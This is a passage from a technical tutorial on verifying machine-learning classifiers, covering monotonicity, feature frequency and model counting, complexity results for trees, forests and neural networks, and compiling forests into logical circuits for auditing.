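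The argument also works when features push in different directions. If income is monotone and debt is anti-monotone for "grant", an applicant who qualifies for a loan will still qualify if her income rises and her debts fall. Shih and colleagues report that a naive Bayes classifier which predicts a US Congressman's party from sixteen votes is not monotone, but this only means that "yes" votes do not all point towards the same party. The classifier amounts to a weighted sum, so each vote on its own still pushes the prediction in a fixed direction.

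But the one-at-a-time argument can fail if the checks skip intermediate instances because they could never occur. Suppose two entries on the application form must always agree. Then no two permitted applications differ in only one of these entries, so the single-feature checks find no violation, but they don't test what happens when both entries change together.

### Weighing one feature against another

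Joint monotonicity gives no answer when one helpful feature rises and another falls, and some expectations concern exactly such exchanges. A lender may expect a payment that is three months late to count at least as heavily as one that is one month late. Chen and Ye (2023), in *How to Address Monotonicity for Model Risk Management?*, define this property for a model that scores risk. If *s* is the number of serious events and *m* the number of milder ones, then

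score(*s*, *m* + *d*) ≤ score(*s* + *d*, *m*)

must hold for every increase *d* and all values of *s*, *m* and the other features. Adding serious events must raise the risk at least as much as adding the same number of milder ones.

For two Boolean features and a class that the events are supposed to push people into, such as "refuse", the test is again an entailment, but with both features fixed. The function with the serious feature absent and the milder one present must entail the function with the serious feature present and the milder one absent.

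A weaker version, which *Monotonic Neural Additive Models* (2022) introduced for credit scoring, applies only when *s* and *m* start out equal. Chen and Ye recommend it for comparing late payments from the last two years with older ones. If a customer has five recent late payments and no older ones, a sixth recent one may give the lender little new information, whereas a first old one would show that the problem goes back years. For Boolean features the two versions are the same, because an instance must lack both features for either one to be added, so they always start out equal.

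A model can violate this expectation even if every feature is monotone on its own. Chen and Ye give an example with invented numbers. The risk of default is 0.3 after one payment more than 60 days late and 0.4 after two. It is 0.2 after one payment between 30 and 59 days late and 0.3 after two. The true risk after one of each is 0.35, but a model that adds the two features' contributions predicts 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5, more than the 0.4 for two payments over 60 days late. If no customer in the data has one of each, the model fits the data perfectly and nobody will notice the fault there. Under this model, a customer with one of each could lower her estimated risk by letting the shorter delay run past 60 days. Chen and Ye add that customers who learn to avoid this combination will keep it out of future data too.

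They found the same fault in a model trained on a public credit dataset called Give Me Some Credit. This model learns a curve for each feature and adds up their values. Its developers had forced each late-payment feature to be monotone and to meet the weaker version of the comparison. A customer with one payment 30 to 59 days late, one 60 to 89 days late and one at least 90 days late got a risk score of 0.8 + 1.4 + 1.7 = 3.9. If her least overdue payment passed 60 days, she would have two payments in the middle group, which together contributed only 1.7, and her score would fall to 3.4.

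### When the expected direction is wrong

A counterexample shows that the classifier and the user disagree, but the user may be wrong. In *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, Koklev (2025) uses economic reasoning, earlier research and evidence from the training data to choose directions for models that predict loan defaults. Koklev also checks that the numbers in each column follow the intended order, which they would not if, say, a 9 in a column of late payments stood for "unknown". When the evidence for a feature is mixed, Koklev does not assume a direction.

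Koklev then trained boosted trees on five credit datasets, with and without forcing them to follow the chosen directions, and compared their AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter. Forcing the directions reduced AUC by at most about 2.9 percent, and typically by less than 0.2 percent on the large datasets. If the chosen directions had been badly wrong for important features, AUC should have fallen more. But a wrong direction for a feature that hardly matters would barely change AUC, so the result does not show that each direction is right.

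Ordinary models often violate such expectations without predicting any better. In *Talking Trees*, Yakushev, Shutova and colleagues (2025) varied one feature at a time in sampled cases and checked whether the prediction moved in the wrong direction. Their reported index implies that standard decision trees had at least one violation in roughly 9 percent of cases for heart disease, 28 percent for criminal reoffending and 50 percent for loan defaults. On the loan data, the standard tree had an AUC of 0.57, while a single tree forced to respect the expected directions reached 0.70. The two trees came from different training programs, which may explain part of the gap. Still, the standard tree's violations look more like noise than real patterns among borrowers.

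A medical example from Chen and Ye is harder to judge. They trained a model on the records of 299 patients with heart failure to predict who would survive. According to the model, high blood pressure and diabetes improved a patient's chances, and smoking was more dangerous than either. Chen and Ye treat this as a fault caused by the small dataset. A model that they forced to follow the expected directions had a slightly lower error rate, 17.6 instead of 18.9 percent. However, if they tested the models on a quarter of the patients, the difference is one patient.

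The expectation may also be wrong for these patients, because they all had heart failure already. High blood pressure may be harmful in the general population but be associated with better survival in this group, for instance if patients diagnosed with it received closer care. A model could then be right to associate the diagnosis with survival, but a doctor would still be wrong to conclude that high blood pressure is protective. The monotonicity test cannot show whether this is the case, since it examines only the classifier.

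Some expectations are about what is fair rather than what is likely. Chen and Ye hold that a felony must always raise a defendant's predicted risk of reoffending at least as much as a misdemeanour, because it is the more serious crime. One of their models gave a contribution of 0.50 for one felony and one misdemeanour but only 0.37 for two felonies, which they call a serious violation of fairness. But more serious past crimes don't necessarily make new ones more probable, and people with mixed records might in fact reoffend more often. The models they compared, with and without the required ordering, had AUCs between 71.7 and 71.9 percent, so accuracy is no reason to prefer one over another. Someone who expects the ordering because they believe it is true of reoffending should be ready to give it up if the data contradict it, though it can still be required as a matter of justice.

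Other expectations fail because the relation has no single direction. Body temperatures of 34 °C and 41 °C are both dangerous, while 37 °C is normal, so a classifier that predicts this correctly will fail the test for "high risk" in both directions. The user can instead split the range at the normal value and test whether temperature is monotone above it and anti-monotone below it.

The errors that are hardest to notice come from holding everything else unchanged. People learn from experience that richer borrowers default less, but richer borrowers also differ from poorer ones in many other ways, and the test holds all of those fixed. One of Koklev's datasets, from the lending platform Lending Club, contains both the borrower's income and the ratio of debt to income. Suppose an applicant earns 40,000 a year and spends 30 percent of it, or 12,000, on debt payments. Doubling her income while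 holding the ratio at 30 percent also doubles her payments, to 24,000. A classifier that predicts a higher risk of default after this change may be reasonable.

The bank is thinking of an applicant whose income doubles while her debts stay the same. Her debt-to-income ratio then falls to 15 percent, so the two applications differ in two features. If the classifier is monotone in income and anti-monotone in the ratio, she is sure to keep her loan. If the check on income alone fails, the bank's expectation may still hold, and the solver can test it directly by lowering the ratio in proportion as income rises.

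## Measuring how common a characteristic is within a class

A single pair of applicants can refute the expectation that a higher income never causes anyone to be refused a loan. But one successful applicant without a job doesn't refute the expectation that most successful applicants have a job, so to test it we have to count how many of them do.

The *frequency* of a feature in a class is the number of class members that have the feature, divided by the number of class members. If *f* is the Boolean function of the class, *x* is the feature and #(...) stands for the number of instances that meet a condition, then

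frequency of *x* in the class = #(*f* = 1 and *x* = 1) / #(*f* = 1).

Logicians call an assignment that satisfies a formula a model of that formula, so they call computing either number *model counting*. In their 2020 paper, Audemard and colleagues also allow replacing *x* with several features, each present or absent, and *f* with several classes. For example, a bank could ask how common it is for successful applicants to be self-employed and have no savings.

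The fruit classifier has these frequencies:

| Feature | Grapefruit | Banana | Apple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweet | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Green | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Round | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |

Both apples are round, so roundness is mandatory for apples. None of the four bananas is round, so roundness is forbidden for bananas. One apple is sweet and the other is green, but neither is both, so the combination "sweet and green" has a frequency of 0 among apples even though each feature alone has a frequency of 1/2. The frequencies of single features therefore don't determine the frequency of a combination.

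A feature may have a frequency of 1/2 in a class simply because it is irrelevant to that class. Flipping an irrelevant feature in any member gives another member, so exactly half of the members have the feature. This explains the frequency of 1/2 for roundness among grapefruits, and for sweetness and greenness among bananas. A frequency of 1/2 does not always mean that a feature is irrelevant, since sweetness has that frequency among apples but is relevant to them.

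If a feature is monotone for a class, every member without the feature has a counterpart in the class that differs only in having it. At least half of the members therefore have the feature, and more than half do if it is relevant. So if having a job is monotone for "grant" and changes the decision for at least one applicant, most instances in the class have a job. The bank's expectation about jobs then adds nothing to an expectation of monotonicity, unless some instances count for more than others.

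### Mandatory and forbidden features need no count

We test whether roundness is mandatory for apples by using a solver to look for an apple that is not round, and whether it is forbidden for bananas by looking for a round banana. Each test takes one solver call and does not require knowing the size of the class. An empty class passes both tests for every feature, so it is worth checking first that the class has members.

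A combination is mandatory only if each of its parts is, so checking this takes one test per feature. Checking whether a combination is forbidden takes a single test of the whole combination, because a class can allow each part but forbid them together, as the apples do with sweetness and greenness.

Counting the members of a class can be much harder than finding one. Suppose a classifier is a list of rules and accepts any instance that satisfies at least one. If no rule contradicts itself, a feature is mandatory exactly when every rule requires it, so we can check this by reading the list. Counting is harder because the rules overlap. The rules "sweet and green" and "green and round" each cover two of the eight fruits, but both cover (1,1,1), so together they cover three fruits instead of four. The textbook correction for overlaps adds or subtracts a term for every group of rules, and thirty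 rules form more than a billion groups.

Audemard and colleagues note that a mandatory feature also appears in every sufficient explanation of every member of the class. If roundness is mandatory for apples, an explanation that left it out would also apply to some fruit that is not round, so it would not be sufficient for the label "apple".

### Counting the members of a class with a decision tree

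Counting is easy for a decision tree because each instance follows exactly one branch to a label. In their 2021 paper, Audemard and colleagues draw a tree for their hollyhock classifier. We can count the members of the class as follows:

1. Find the branches that end in "yes". There are two. The first requires heart-shaped leaves and deciduous foliage. The second requires deciduous foliage, large flowers and a light green stem, but no heart-shaped leaves.
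2. Count the features that each branch leaves open. The first leaves two open, so 2^2 = 4 instances follow it. The second leaves none open, so one instance follows it.
3. Add the results. The class has 5 of the 16 possible instances, and the other 11 are outside it.
4. To find the frequency of large flowers, count again with that feature fixed to 1. The first branch now leaves only the stem open and contributes 2, while the second still contributes 1. The frequency is 3/5.

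The same steps give 1 for deciduous foliage, 4/5 for heart-shaped leaves and 3/5 for a light green stem. The amount of computation grows with the number of branches in the tree, not with the number of possible instances.

This method does not work for a random forest, where an instance follows a branch in every tree. Suppose the first of three trees votes "yes" if feature *a* is present, the second votes "yes" if *b* is present, and the third always votes "no". A majority then requires both features, so the forest accepts a quarter of all instances. If the second tree tested *a* as well, the forest would accept half. Each tree accepts the same number of instances in both forests, so we cannot calculate how many instances the forest accepts from the trees' separate counts. Tree ensembles therefore need their own tools, and both *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* (2025)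 and *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (2026) deal with measurement in such models.

### The share of a class and the share of a group

The share of a class that has a feature is easily confused with the share of instances with the feature that belong to the class. All apples are round, but only half of the round instances are apples, since the other two are a grapefruit and the unlabelled fruit. Both shares have the number of round apples as their numerator, but the denominator is the number of apples for the first and the number of round instances for the second.

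Fairness measures mostly use the second kind of share. *Demographic parity*, for example, requires that the share of women who get a loan equal the share of men who do. *Equal opportunity* requires the same equality among applicants who would repay. The frequency of women among successful applicants is a poor substitute because it also depends on how many women apply. If 200 women and 1,800 men apply and the bank accepts half of each group, women make up only 10 percent of the successful applicants.

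If we know how common the feature is overall, we can convert one share into the other. Equal acceptance rates for women and men mean that women are as common among the successful applicants as among all applicants. When every possible instance counts once, women and men each make up half of the instances, so the rates are equal exactly when the frequency of women among the successful applicants is 1/2.

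### Counting every instance once, or by its probability

The counts so far include every possible instance once, however many real cases match it. A bank that wants to know about its customers needs a count that weights each instance by its probability. The formula for the frequency stays the same, but each of the two counts becomes a sum of probabilities.

If the features are independent, the probability of an instance is the product of the probabilities of its feature values. For the hollyhock classifier, suppose that 50 percent of the plants a botanist sees have deciduous foliage, 10 percent have heart-shaped leaves, 90 percent have large flowers and 80 percent have a light green stem. The first "yes" branch has a probability of 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, and the second has a probability of 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.324. The class has a total probability of 0.374, so the frequency of heart-shaped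 leaves within the class is 0.05/0.374, or about 13 percent.

| Feature | Share of all plants | Frequency in the class, each instance once | Frequency in the class, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciduous foliage | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Heart-shaped leaves | 10% | 80% | 13.4% |
| Large flowers | 90% | 60% | 98.7% |
| Light green stem | 80% | 60% | 97.3% |

A botanist who expects most plants in this class to have heart-shaped leaves would be right by the unweighted count but badly wrong about the plants she will meet. The two frequencies differ for the same classifier because the unweighted one counts every possible plant it accepts equally, while the weighted one counts each according to how likely it is to occur.

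When features are independent, the baseline for a feature's weighted frequency is its share of all cases, instead of 1/2. An irrelevant feature is exactly as common in the class as among all cases, and a monotone feature is at least as common. Heart-shaped leaves are still somewhat more common in the class (13.4 percent) than among all plants (10 percent).

Weighting instances by probability does not change which features are mandatory or forbidden, as long as every possible instance has a probability above zero. It also removes a dependence on how numbers are encoded. Suppose a classifier grants a loan to anyone with an income above 30,000, and the encoding has thresholds at 30,000 and 50,000. Two of the three income bands are in the class, so "above 50,000" has an unweighted frequency of 1/2. If we add a threshold at 40,000, which doesn't affect the classifier's decisions, three of the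 four bands are in the class and the frequency falls to 1/3. The weighted frequency stays the same because the two new bands together have the same probability as the band they replace.

The weights are only as accurate as the estimates behind them, and independence is a strong assumption. If half of all applicants have savings and half have a permanent contract, independence implies that a quarter have both, but the actual share could be anywhere from zero to a half.

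### The cost of weighted counts

For a decision tree, a weighted count is about as easy to compute as an unweighted one. In *Handling Missing Data in Decision Trees*, Khosravi, Vergari and colleagues (2020) handle missing entries by averaging the tree's output over all ways of filling them in, weighted by probability. They prove that this average is a sum over the tree's branches. If only one entry is known, such as the applicant's sex, the average for a yes/no tree is the acceptance rate for that group. The features need not be independent. The distribution only has to give the probability of any partial set of values quickly, as several common families of distributions do. For arbitrary pairs of model and distribution, computing this average is NP-hard.

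Khosravi and colleagues extend the sum to forests that add up the outputs of their trees, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. The extended sum gives a forest's average score, but not the share of instances for which a majority of trees vote "yes". In both small forests above, one third of the votes are "yes" on average, but one forest accepts a quarter of all instances and the other accepts half.

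*On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues, 2020) collects results on computing the average output of other models when features are independent. The average is quick to compute for decision trees and certain compiled circuits. Computing it is #P-hard for the kind of rule lists described above and for logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability, even if all instances are equally likely.

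Counting the instances that a weighted sum accepts is also #P-complete, according to *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020), but it is easy when the weights are small whole numbers. A program can go through the features one by one, as in the test for irrelevance, and record the number of ways to reach each total. In the classifier that answers "yes" if 5*a* + 5*b* + *c* is at least 10, there is one way to reach 10 and one way to reach 11, so the class has two members. Within it, *a* and *b* have a frequency of 1, and the irrelevant feature *c* has a frequency of 1/2. For a weighted count, the program records the probability of each total instead.

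*Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) compares questions about one prediction with questions about the whole model. Counting was equally hard in both versions for every type of model analysed there, although some yes/no questions were harder in one version than in the other.

For logical formulas in general, counting is the main difficulty, and weights add little to it. *Constrained Counting and Sampling* (2018) shows how to turn a weighted count into an ordinary one when the probabilities are fractions whose denominator is a power of two, such as 3/4. For a feature that is present with probability 3/4, the new formula adds two variables, which have four possible settings, and makes the feature present in three of them and absent in the fourth. Each instance then contributes to the ordinary count in proportion to its probability. The conversion takes linear time, although finer probabilities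 need more extra variables. *Solving Restricted Versions of #SAT Faster than 2^m* (2026) extends its counting algorithms for two restricted types of formula to handle weights without increasing their time complexity.

The weighted count that takes the least computation uses real cases as the distribution. A bank with 100,000 past applications can run the classifier on each one and count how many of the accepted applications come from people with a job. Van den Broeck and colleagues point out that one pass over the data is enough to average any model's output this way. But this count gives no weight to combinations of characteristics that are missing from the records, so it cannot show how the classifier would treat a new kind of applicant.

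### Estimating a frequency from a sample

When an exact count would take too long, one can draw members of the class at random and see what share of them have the feature. *Hoeffding's inequality* limits the error of such an estimate. With *m* independent draws, the probability that the estimate is off by ε or more is at most

2 exp(−2*m*ε²).

For an error below 0.01 with 95 percent confidence, this bound must be at most 0.05, so *m* must be at least ln(40) / (2 × 0.01²), or 18,445 class members. This number does not depend on the number of features or the size of the class. Reducing the error to 0.001 takes a hundred times as many members.

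The same sample can be used for several features, but it must be somewhat larger for all the estimates to be accurate at once. For twenty features, a sample of 33,424 members is enough to keep all twenty errors below 0.01 with 95 percent confidence.

The difficulty is in finding the members. The simplest method is to draw instances at random and discard those outside the class. Since 5 of the 16 possible plants are hollyhocks, finding 18,445 hollyhocks takes about 59,000 draws. But if a class has sixty Boolean features and requires forty particular ones to be present, only one instance in about 1.1 trillion belongs to it. A sample of the same size would then take about 2 × 10^16 draws, or more than 600 years at a million draws per second, and a billion draws would most likely find no members. If the classifier is a decision tree with a single "yes" branch, the members can be counted exactly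 without sampling. The branch leaves twenty features open, so the class has 2^20 members.

Drawing from real cases has the same problem when the class is rare among them. If a classifier flags one payment in 10,000 as fraud, collecting a sample of 18,445 flagged payments requires classifying about 184 million payments. A smaller sample may still be useful, but with 185 flagged payments the error is only guaranteed to be at most 0.1.

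A sample also cannot prove that a feature is mandatory. Even if all 18,445 sampled members have it, up to about one member in 6,000 could lack it, at 95 percent confidence. A solver could settle the question by searching directly for a member without the feature.

### Size, overlap and distance from a prototype

The denominator of the frequency formula is the size of the class. Audemard and colleagues suggest that a class much larger or smaller than the user expected may indicate a fault in the training data. Weighting the count can change the size of a class, just as it can change frequencies. The hollyhock class contains 31 percent of all possible plants, but 37 percent of the plants that the botanist in the example above would meet.

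The overlap between two classes, such as the 1/5 for grapefruits and bananas, is also a ratio of model counts. A weighted version would show how often the ambiguity arises in practice. If fruits that are neither sweet, green nor round hardly ever occur, the weighted overlap of grapefruits and bananas is close to zero.

To find the distance of a class from a prototype, we search for the member that differs from the prototype in the most features. With a decision tree, we take each "yes" branch, count the features on which it contradicts the prototype, and add the features it leaves open, since those can all differ too. The largest total is the distance. If the prototype of a hollyhock has all four features, the first branch gives 0 + 2 and the second gives 1 + 0, so the distance is 2. Audemard and colleagues expect a good prototype to be central, meaning that the class has no smaller distance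 from any other member. The plant with all four features meets this condition, as do two other members.

A single member, however improbable, may cause a large distance, so it is worth checking how common such distant members are before blaming the classifier.

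## Which model types can be checked quickly, and how others are compiled

An algorithm can count the members of a class in one pass over the branches of a decision tree, but this method doesn't work for a random forest. In 2021, Audemard and colleagues showed that the same contrast holds for many other queries and types of model. They studied seven types of yes/no classifier and nine queries, three for explaining a prediction and six for verifying the classifier. A query is *tractable* for a type of model if some algorithm answers it in time that grows at most polynomially with the size of the model.

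| Type of model | How it reaches "yes" | Tractable queries |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | the instance's branch ends in "yes" | 9 of 9 |
| DNF formula | at least one rule in a list applies | 0 of 9 |
| Decision list | the first rule that applies has the label "yes" | 0 of 9 |
| Random forest | most trees vote "yes" | 0 of 9 |
| Boosted trees | a weighted majority of trees votes "yes" | 0 of 9 |
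| Multilayer perceptron | layers of weighted sums, each compared with a threshold | 0 of 9 |
| Binarized network | the same, but with weights of 1 and −1 only | 0 of 9 |

All nine queries are NP-hard for the six types with a zero. Some queries return a list of instances, which can be too long to print quickly whatever the model. A decision tree passes these queries if an algorithm can always produce the next instance after a short wait. For the other types, finding even one instance is NP-hard.

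### Comparing the branches of a decision tree

To test whether a feature is monotone in a decision tree, we condition the tree on each value of the feature, replacing every test of the feature with the subtree for that value. This gives one tree for the value 0 and one for the value 1. A violation is an instance that follows a "yes" branch in the tree for 0 and a "no" branch in the tree for 1. Two branches share an instance unless they require opposite values of some feature, so we can find every violation by comparing each "yes" branch of the first tree with each "no" branch of the second.

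The hollyhock classifier is a short example. Without heart-shaped leaves, the only "yes" branch requires deciduous foliage, large flowers and a light green stem. With heart-shaped leaves, the only "no" branch requires non-deciduous foliage. No plant can meet both foliage requirements, so there is no violation and heart-shaped leaves are monotone. To test irrelevance, we also compare a "yes" branch with heart-shaped leaves to a "no" branch without them. The first requires only deciduous foliage, and the second covers deciduous plants that lack large flowers. These branches are compatible, so the leaves are relevant.

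A tree with 1,000 branches requires at most 250,000 such comparisons in each direction, the number of pairs when half of its branches end in "yes" and half in "no". Questions about the class "no" are no harder, because swapping the labels at the ends of the branches turns them into questions about "yes".

In a forest, an instance follows one branch in every tree. A forest of 100 trees with 100 branches each has 10^200 combinations of branches, although many are contradictory, so no instance can follow them. Three such trees have at most a million combinations, and a computer can check them all. The difficulty therefore comes from the number of trees, and any algorithm for large forests needs a better method than listing combinations.

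### Two short proofs of hardness

The proofs start from *satisfiability*, the standard NP-hard problem of deciding whether any assignment makes a logical formula true. The formula is a list of clauses that must all hold. Each clause lists alternatives, such as "sweet or not green", and holds if at least one of them does.

Take any such formula *A* and a new feature *x* that does not occur in it. Now consider a classifier that answers "yes" if "*A* and *x*" is true:

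- If nothing satisfies *A*, the classifier always answers "no", so *x* is irrelevant.
- If some assignment satisfies *A*, adding *x* to that assignment gives "yes" and leaving it out gives "no", so *x* is relevant.

A fast test for irrelevance would therefore give a fast test for satisfiability. For monotonicity, the classifier is "*A* and not *x*". If nothing satisfies *A*, the answer is again always "no", and *x* is monotone. If some assignment satisfies *A*, the answer for that assignment is "yes" when *x* is false and "no" when *x* is true, so *x* is not monotone.

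These classifiers are lists of clauses, which few people deploy, but the other models can represent such a list without becoming much larger. For a formula with *k* clauses, Audemard and colleagues build a random forest with one tree per clause and *k* − 1 further trees that always vote "no". The tree for a clause checks its alternatives in turn and votes "yes" as soon as it finds one that holds. The forest has 2*k* − 1 trees, so a majority takes *k* votes, and all *k* clause trees must vote "yes" to reach it. For example, if *A* has three clauses, "*A* and *x*" has four. The forest then has seven trees and accepts an instance only if all four clause trees vote "yes".

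Boosted trees can reproduce this forest by giving every tree the same weight. A multilayer perceptron needs one neuron per clause. The neuron for "*a* or not *b*", for example, computes *a* − *b* and outputs 1 if the result is at least 0, so it outputs 0 only when *a* is 0 and *b* is 1. A final neuron outputs 1 if all the clause neurons do.

Popular tools for boosted trees, such as XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost, attach a score to each leaf instead of a weight to each tree. This format is at least as general, since it can represent a random forest by giving each leaf a score of 1 or −1. De Colnet and Marquis point out in *On Translations between ML Models for XAI Purposes* that all nine queries are therefore NP-hard for these models too.

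For DNF formulas, the difficulty of a query can depend on the class, which the table does not show. A DNF formula cannot always imitate a list of clauses efficiently, but it can efficiently describe the instances that violate one, using one rule per clause. The instances that satisfy *A* then form the formula's "no" class. This is enough to prove hardness because the paper counts a query as tractable only if it is quick for both classes. We can find a mandatory feature of the "yes" class by reading the rules, as we saw in the section on frequency, but finding one for the "no" class is NP-hard. Irrelevance and monotonicity are hard for both classes, because a feature that is irrelevant to one is irrelevant to the other, and a feature that is monotone for one is anti-monotone for the other.

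### What hardness means for one trained model

NP-hardness describes the worst case in a family of models, so the bank's forest may still be easy to check. Almost half of the trees in the proof's forests ignore the instance, and no ordinary training program would produce such forests. Audemard and colleagues write that experiments are needed to find out how hard the queries are in practice.

The label "NP-hard" also covers problems of very different difficulty. For example, the table has the same zero for counting the inputs in a class as for tests that take a single solver call.

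Testing whether a feature is irrelevant is NP-hard even for forests whose trees have depth at most three, because satisfiability is NP-hard even when no clause has more than three alternatives. If every tree has depth one, the forest is equivalent to a weighted sum with small whole-number weights, so irrelevance is quick to test. Boosting can remove this advantage by giving the trees weights with many digits.

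*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) cites a result by Soltanalian about one common type of neural network. Even with random noise added to every weight, no exact verification method has a polynomial expected running time, unless randomised algorithms can solve every problem in NP quickly. This suggests that hard instances are not just rare coincidences that a small change to the model would remove. But the noise is added to networks designed to be hard, so networks produced by ordinary training may still be easier.

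The worst case matters more if the developer wants to hide something. A developer who knows an assignment that satisfies a difficult formula *A* can build "*A* and *x*" into a model, and an auditor may then be unable to find the instances in which *x* affects the output. Wurm also describes a stronger result by Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, a developer can plant a backdoor in a network so that no efficient method can distinguish the network from an honestly trained one. An auditor who suspects concealment therefore should not assume that solvers will be as fast as they are on ordinary models.

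### Neural networks with numerical inputs

The results so far concern features with two values, but most neural networks take numbers as inputs. They consist of *ReLU* units, which output their weighted sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Testing these networks for monotonicity is *co-NP-complete*, meaning that a counterexample is quick to check once found, and that the test is as hard as any problem with this property. Wurm gives a new proof but notes that an earlier study of rules extracted from networks had already established the result.

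The proof uses the same idea as "*A* and not *x*". Wurm turns a formula *A* into a network whose output *g* is always 0 if nothing satisfies *A* and reaches 1 if something does. A final unit outputs max(0, *g* − *t*), where *t* is a new input between 0 and 1. If nothing satisfies *A*, the output is always 0 and therefore monotone in *t*. Otherwise, for some instance, the output falls from 1 to 0 as *t* rises from 0 to 1.

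With numerical inputs, such a network might give a wrong result for a value like 0.5, which is neither true nor false. Wurm avoids this by making the network count satisfied clauses so that an input between 0 and 1 never scores more than the yes/no input to which it rounds. If a formula with *m* clauses is unsatisfiable, every input then scores at most *m* − 1, and subtracting *m* − 1 before the last ReLU unit turns every score into 0.

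The paper puts two versions of irrelevance in the same complexity class. *Counterfactual fairness*, as Wurm defines it, requires that switching a protected feature never changes the label. *Non-interference* is stricter and requires that a set of secret inputs never changes the output at all. *Interval verification*, Wurm's term for checking whether a network's output stays within given limits for all inputs in a given range, is also co-NP-complete for ReLU networks. Existing verification tools can do this sort of check. To test monotonicity with such a tool, one duplicates the network, ties together all inputs except the one under test, and checks the difference between the outputs.

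Wurm doubts that exact non-interference is a sensible requirement for a trained network. If the secret input correlates with anything in the training data, the network will almost certainly use it a little, and so fail the test by a margin too small to matter. This objection is weaker for labels, since a tiny change in the score changes the label only near the threshold. But some possible instances will often be that close. A bank that feeds a protected feature into a network should therefore expect a counterexample, and needs to find out how many applicants the feature could affect.

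Networks with smooth *sigmoidal* units, whose output rises gradually from 0 to 1, are even harder to check. Testing their monotonicity is at least as hard as deciding whether a statement about polynomials holds for all real numbers, which most researchers believe is harder than any problem in co-NP. Wurm thinks this is why existing monotonicity checkers either accept only piecewise linear models, like ReLU networks, or don't guarantee that they find every violation. The result assumes exact real arithmetic, whereas computers round numbers, but rounding doesn't make the problem easy. Wurm reports that Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer showed that some verification questions for networks in rounded arithmetic are complete for PSPACE, a class that contains all of NP and co-NP.

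### From a forest to a circuit

If a model's own form makes the queries hard, we can try to convert it into a form that makes them easy. This is called *compilation*. The result is a logical circuit that labels every instance as the model does, but whose structure allows quick answers. Audemard and colleagues explained in 2020 how to do this for a random forest. There are four steps:

1. Write each tree as a set of conditions. For every tree and class, list the branches that end in that class, and introduce a variable for the tree's vote, which is true exactly when the instance follows one of them. The first tree in the fruit forest, for example, votes "grapefruit" if the fruit is both sweet and green or neither.
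2. Add a counter that compares the number of votes with the threshold. One way is to go through the trees in order. At least *j* of the first *i* trees vote "yes" if at least *j* of the first *i* − 1 do, or if tree *i* does and at least *j* − 1 of the earlier ones do. For 100 trees and a threshold of 51 votes, this takes at most 5,100 small conditions.
3. Select a class by conditioning. To examine apples, fix the output "apple" to 1 and simplify.
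4. Compile the result.

The first three steps are quick and produce a circuit not much larger than the forest, but the circuit is still as hard to query as the forest. The fourth step, compilation, is the difficult one. A typical compiler picks a feature, fixes it to 0 and then to 1, and continues with what remains in each case. If the remainder splits into parts that share no features, the compiler handles each part separately. It also stores its results so that it can reuse them when the same remainder appears again.

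For apples, the compiler might start with roundness. A fruit that is not round never gets enough votes, so that case is finished. If the fruit is round, the compiler turns to sweetness. A sweet fruit must then not be green, and a fruit that is not sweet must be green. The result is

round and ((sweet and not green) or (not sweet and green)).

Another method builds the circuit from the bottom up. It starts with the features and combines the compiled circuits for two parts wherever the original joins them with "and" or "or". Combining two circuits takes time proportional to the product of their sizes, but a long series of combinations can take exponential time because the intermediate circuits can keep growing.

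### Why some circuits are easy to count

The circuit for apples is *decomposable*, meaning that the parts joined by an "and" never share a feature. Roundness, for example, occurs only on the left of the first "and". The circuit is also *deterministic*, meaning that no instance satisfies more than one of the parts joined by an "or". No fruit is both sweet and not sweet, so no fruit satisfies both alternatives in the inner brackets.

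With these two properties, we can count the members of the class in a single pass from the inside out. Each feature is present in half of all instances, so "sweet" and "not sweet" each get the share 1/2. At an "and" we multiply the shares, and at an "or" we add them:

- "sweet and not green" has a share of 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, and so does "not sweet and green".
- The "or" has a share of 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2.
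- The whole circuit has a share of 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4.

A quarter of the eight fruits is two, which is the number of apples in the table of all fruits. To find the frequency of sweetness among apples, we repeat the pass with a share of 1 for "sweet" and 0 for "not sweet". The result is again 1/4, but now of the four sweet fruits, so one of the two apples is sweet and the frequency is 1/2. If the features are independent but their values are not equally common, the same pass gives the weighted frequency when we use the actual probabilities as shares.

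Each rule fails without its corresponding property. The formula "sweet and (sweet or green)" is not decomposable. It is true of half of all fruits, but multiplying the shares of its two parts gives 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8. The formula "sweet or green" is decomposable but not deterministic, since a fruit can be both. Adding the shares gives 1/2 + 1/2 = 1, although only three quarters of fruits qualify. The equivalent formula "sweet or (not sweet and green)" is deterministic, and adding its shares gives the correct 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4.

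Decomposability alone is enough to check whether a class has any members. An "or" can be satisfied if any of its parts can. An "and" can be satisfied if all of its parts can, because parts that share no features cannot conflict. Decomposable circuits are called DNNF circuits, and those that are also deterministic are called d-DNNF circuits.

### What each query requires

Audemard and colleagues list circuit operations that are enough to answer each query. Every query uses conditioning to select a class or fix a feature. The table shows the other operations each verification query uses and a form of circuit in which all these operations are quick.

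| Verification query | Further operations | Form of circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory or forbidden features | check whether any assignment satisfies the circuit | decomposable |
| List of a class's members, or of instances with several labels or none | produce satisfying assignments one by one | decomposable |
| Distance of a class from a prototype | find the satisfying assignments with the highest or lowest score | decomposable |
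| Size of a class, frequency of a feature, number of instances with several labels or none, overlap of two classes | count satisfying assignments | decomposable and deterministic |
| Smallest change from one class to another | join two circuits, find the assignments with the lowest score | decomposable, deterministic and structured |
| Irrelevant features | eliminate the vote variables, test equivalence | structured, with decisions on single variables |
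| Monotone features | eliminate the vote variables, test entailment | structured, with decisions on single variables |

A circuit is *structured* if it divides the features into groups in the same way throughout. We can compare two circuits that share this grouping by going through them together. Ordered decision diagrams, which test the features in the same order on every path, are the best-known example of structured circuits.

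Eliminating the variables for the individual trees' votes can be slow for most types of deterministic circuit. But the features determine every vote, so each instance has exactly one setting of the votes. If the circuit consists of decisions on single variables, we can therefore replace every decision on a vote with an "or", and the result is still deterministic.

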